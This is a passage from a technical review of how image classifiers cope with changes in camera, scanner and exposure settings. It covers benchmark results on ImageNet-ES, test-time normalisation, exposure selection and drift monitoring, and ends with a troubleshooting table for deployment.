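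| Cropping, resizing and flipping, half the images real captures | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |

Adding AugMix and a second strong augmentation method, DeepAugment, raised accuracy on simulated corruptions by almost six points but slightly lowered it on real photographs. This extends the pattern that Taori and colleagues found to a shift caused by camera settings. Training with real captures raised accuracy on the photographs by about six points. These captures came from the same camera and monitor as the test images, though with different pictures and mostly different settings, so the gain may be smaller on another camera.

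Large pretrained models did far better. The table shows accuracy under automatic exposure, as measured by Baek and colleagues.

| Network | Training images | Original | ImageNet-ES | ImageNet-ES Diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 86.0 | 32.1 | 17.6 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 87.8 | 41.1 | 21.9 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 88.1 | 62.0 | 33.6 |
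| SwinV2-B | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 91.9 | 60.0 | 30.8 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 2 billion captioned images | 94.9 | 79.0 | 45.5 |
| DINOv2-g | 142 million images | 94.7 | 84.3 | 62.8 |

These scores are much higher than anything available in 2020, but it is hard to say how much of the gain is effective robustness. ResNet-152 and EfficientNet-B3 are within 0.3 points of each other on the original pictures but 21 points apart on ImageNet-ES, so no baseline that predicts shifted accuracy from original accuracy fits well. A line fitted to the logit-transformed accuracies of the seven tested networks that used only the 1,000-class ImageNet data misses EfficientNet-B3 by 15 points. By the same rough calculation, the four large pretrained models range from 7 points below the line to 9 above it. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of gradually increasing simulated shifts, attributes part of the robustness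 of larger models to their higher ordinary accuracy.

The two papers that introduced these datasets did not test a network trained with DRO, nor did two follow-up studies from 2026, so it is unknown whether DRO helps against these real camera settings. The experiment would be fairly easy because the ImageNet-ES validation set has 64 manual exposures of every picture. Group DRO could treat each exposure as a group, leaving out those that hide the object, and would not need a simulator or a distance. The obvious baseline is ERM on the same photographs.

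### Broader training data

Pretraining on varied images requires no data from the new device, so it is the natural remedy to try first. It helps less on real-world data than on controlled datasets. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), starting from ImageNet weights raised a ResNet-18's score from 62.4% to 81.5% on controlled datasets but only from 53.9% to 61.6% on real-world ones.

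The features of large models also contain traces of the camera. The camera-recognition experiment used 730 scenes, each photographed with both a modern smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one picture, a model had to find the other picture of the same scene in a collection. One model was almost perfect when the rest of the collection came from the other type of camera. Its success rate fell below 85% when the rest came from the same type of camera as the given picture, because the model's features are more similar for pictures from the same type of camera.

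In a related test with JPEG compression, a nearest-neighbour classifier was almost as accurate as usual when all its stored examples had a different compression level from the test image. It did much worse when only the examples of the correct class had a different level. So a camera trace does most harm when device and label are correlated, and a hospital can reduce the problem by collecting images of each diagnosis on every scanner. Contrastive vision-language models were the most sensitive, and training them with stronger augmentation reduced the traces.

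Fine-tuning can undo some of the benefit of pretraining. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) describes a remedy from 2022 that blends the weights before and after fine-tuning,

θ = (1 − a)θ_pretrained + aθ_fine-tuned,

with a between 0 and 1. This gave CLIP a good balance between accuracy on familiar and shifted images, and the blended network takes no longer to run. The choice of a is one more setting to tune on a held-out device.

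### Adapting the network to the new device

Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract a mean μ from each activation and divide by a standard deviation s. Both values normally come from the training images. Suppose a unit has μ = 4 and s = 2, and a darker scanner halves its activations. An activation that was 6, with a normalised value of (6 − 4)/2 = 1, is now 3, with a normalised value of (3 − 4)/2 = −0.5. Recomputing the mean and standard deviation from the new scanner's images gives 2 and 1, which restores the normalised value to (3 − 2)/1 = 1.

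This needs a batch of unlabelled images and almost no computation. Eastwood and colleagues found that it worked well between the hospitals of CAMELYON17, but it did not work well on ImageNet-ES. Baek and colleagues tried three versions there, on a ResNet-18 with automatic exposure. The first used only statistics from the test images, the second blended them with the training statistics, and the third, TENT, also adjusted the layers to make the predictions more confident.

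| Method | ImageNet-ES | ImageNet-ES Diverse |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 39.2 | 13.1 |
| New statistics | 30.7 | 15.8 |
| Blended statistics | 34.2 | 20.0 |
| TENT | 32.0 | 16.0 |
| Choosing among 27 exposures | 73.8 | 34.6 |

All three lowered accuracy on ImageNet-ES but raised it by up to seven points on the harder dataset. A likely reason these results differ from those for the hospitals is that new statistics correct a change shared by the whole batch, such as a stain or a lamp, while automatic exposure varies from picture to picture.

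New statistics also reflect changes in what the images show. Suppose tumour patches give an activation of 6 and healthy ones 2, in equal numbers during training, so that a tumour patch has a normalised value of 1. If 90% of a new hospital's patches contain tumour, the mean rises to 5.6, the standard deviation falls to 1.2, and the same patch has a value of 0.33 although the scanner has not changed. Transformers mostly use a kind of normalisation that stores no statistics, so this remedy doesn't apply to them.

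Eastwood and colleagues' feature restoration also needs only unlabelled images from the new device, and it can correct more complicated changes than a shift of mean and scale. It has the same weakness when the mix of diagnoses changes, and Baek and colleagues did not test it.

### Adapting the camera to the network

No adjustment of the network can recover detail that the sensor never recorded. Baek and colleagues propose Lens, a method that changes the exposure instead. It photographs the scene at several settings, runs the classifier on each picture, and keeps the one with the highest top-class probability. This requires control of the camera during capture and a still scene, but no labels or training.

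Lens raised average accuracy across 12 model configurations from 59.8% with automatic exposure to 85.6% on ImageNet-ES, and from 34.2% to 59.8% on ImageNet-ES Diverse. Capturing all 27 pictures takes 2.4 seconds. With six randomly chosen settings, which take about half a second, the ResNet-18 kept nearly all of its gain on ImageNet-ES and about two thirds of it on ImageNet-ES Diverse.

Much of the gain on the printed pictures came from avoiding automatic exposure rather than from adapting to each scene. The best single setting, chosen afterwards using the labels, averaged 58.3% on these pictures, only 1.5 points below Lens. On ImageNet-ES it averaged 73.4%, so adapting to the scene mattered more there.

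*Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to CLIP. Its method keeps the exposures whose internal features look most like those of ordinary ImageNet pictures and combines their predictions by voting. With automatic exposure, CLIP scored 49.0% on ImageNet-ES and 37.7% on ImageNet-ES Diverse. The best method that adapts the model after capture reached 58.2% and 41.7%, choosing the most confident exposure gave 82.5% and 61.1%, and voting gave 87.9% and 67.3%. The same research group built both datasets and the last two methods.

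Lens did much less well in an independent test. Yuan and colleagues tried it on their four sets of photographs of 20 reprinted pictures, and on four scale models (a dog, two cars and a frog).

| Test | Automatic exposure | Lens | Best exposure in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-ES Diverse, same 20 pictures | 28.4 | 49.0 | 74.6 |
| Small print, 28 mm lens | 53.9 | 52.3 | 79.2 |
| Small print, 70 mm lens | 60.9 | 59.5 | 81.3 |
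| Large print, 28 mm lens | 86.3 | 85.1 | 94.7 |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6 | 87.0 | 95.8 |
| Four real objects | 62.5 | 51.4 | 97.9 |

Lens beat automatic exposure only on the original photographs. Yuan and colleagues suggest the original camera may have set its exposure for the large white page, leaving the small picture on it too dark, but they could not check this without the uncropped files. If so, pointing the camera's light meter at the object would have solved part of the problem. Twenty pictures and four objects are too few to be conclusive, and Lens still helped some networks in the new tests. But a large gain over one badly exposed baseline is weak evidence that a method will help elsewhere.

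The last column overstates how much remains to be gained because it counts a picture as correct if any exposure gives the right answer. A classifier with an independent 5% chance of being right on each exposure would have a 75% chance of being right at least once in 27 exposures. That chance would be even higher for the real objects, which had 288 exposures.

### Monitoring after deployment

A device that passed every test can still change later. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) compared open-source tools for detecting such changes. They trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and applied them to two others, which had matching classes but showed different places and were collected in different ways. On one of these, a ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%.

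Some of the tools compare a window of recent images with a reference set, using the features just before the network's last layer. These generally detected the shift more often as the window grew from 16 images to 64, though the Cramér–von Mises test did well even with 16. Detectors that score each image separately ran within milliseconds but were far less reliable. Their AUC was between 0.71 and 0.77, and at a threshold that correctly identified 95% of one kind of image, they misclassified at least 83% of the other.

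Windows are therefore the better choice for a scanner, where a delay of several hours is usually acceptable. A laboratory that scans eight slides an hour and uses one image per slide fills a window of 64 in a working day. The alarm threshold should be based on windows of ordinary images from different days. Even at a false alarm rate of 1% per window, a system that checks 100 windows a day will raise about one false alarm daily.

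An alarm indicates that the images have changed, but not whether accuracy has fallen. Scanning the same reference slide every morning helps to distinguish a change in the scanner from a change in patients or staining. Measuring accuracy still requires labels. About 140 independent labeled images are enough to estimate an accuracy near 90% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence.

### From symptom to next step

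| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy on a random split, low accuracy on a new device | The network recognises devices, slides or patients | Split by device and patient, and collect every class on every device |
| Robust training and ERM give nearly the same results | The radius is too small or the search too weak | Check that perturbed images have a clearly higher loss, then try larger radii |
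| Accuracy falls on all devices and predictions become flat | The ambiguity set includes images that hide the label | Reduce the radius or the range of settings |
| Effective robustness is positive but relative robustness is negative | The method gives up too much ordinary accuracy | Use the ordinary network, or try a much smaller radius |
| Accuracy improves on simulated corruptions but not on real captures | The simulation lacks a change that the device makes | Capture the same scenes on both devices and inspect the differences |
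| Results differ by several points between seeds | There are too few slides, sites or devices | Run more seeds, and add sites before adding images from the same ones |
| Accuracy holds on rescans but falls at a new hospital | Patients, staining or labelling differ | Have the same experts label both sets, then compare accuracy by group and stain |
| New normalisation statistics restore accuracy | The new device changes all images in a similar way | Keep the new statistics if they also work on a small labelled sample |
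| Many images are too dark, saturated or blurred for experts to label | The sensor did not record the evidence | Correct the exposure or focus before training again |
| One held-out device falls below the required accuracy | It makes a change that no training device makes | Collect labelled images from it and train again before using it |
| Every held-out device meets the requirement | The training devices cover the changes tested so far | Check a labelled sample from the new device, then deploy and monitor for drift |
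| The drift monitor raises repeated alarms | The scanner, stain or patients have changed | Scan the reference slide and label about 140 recent images |
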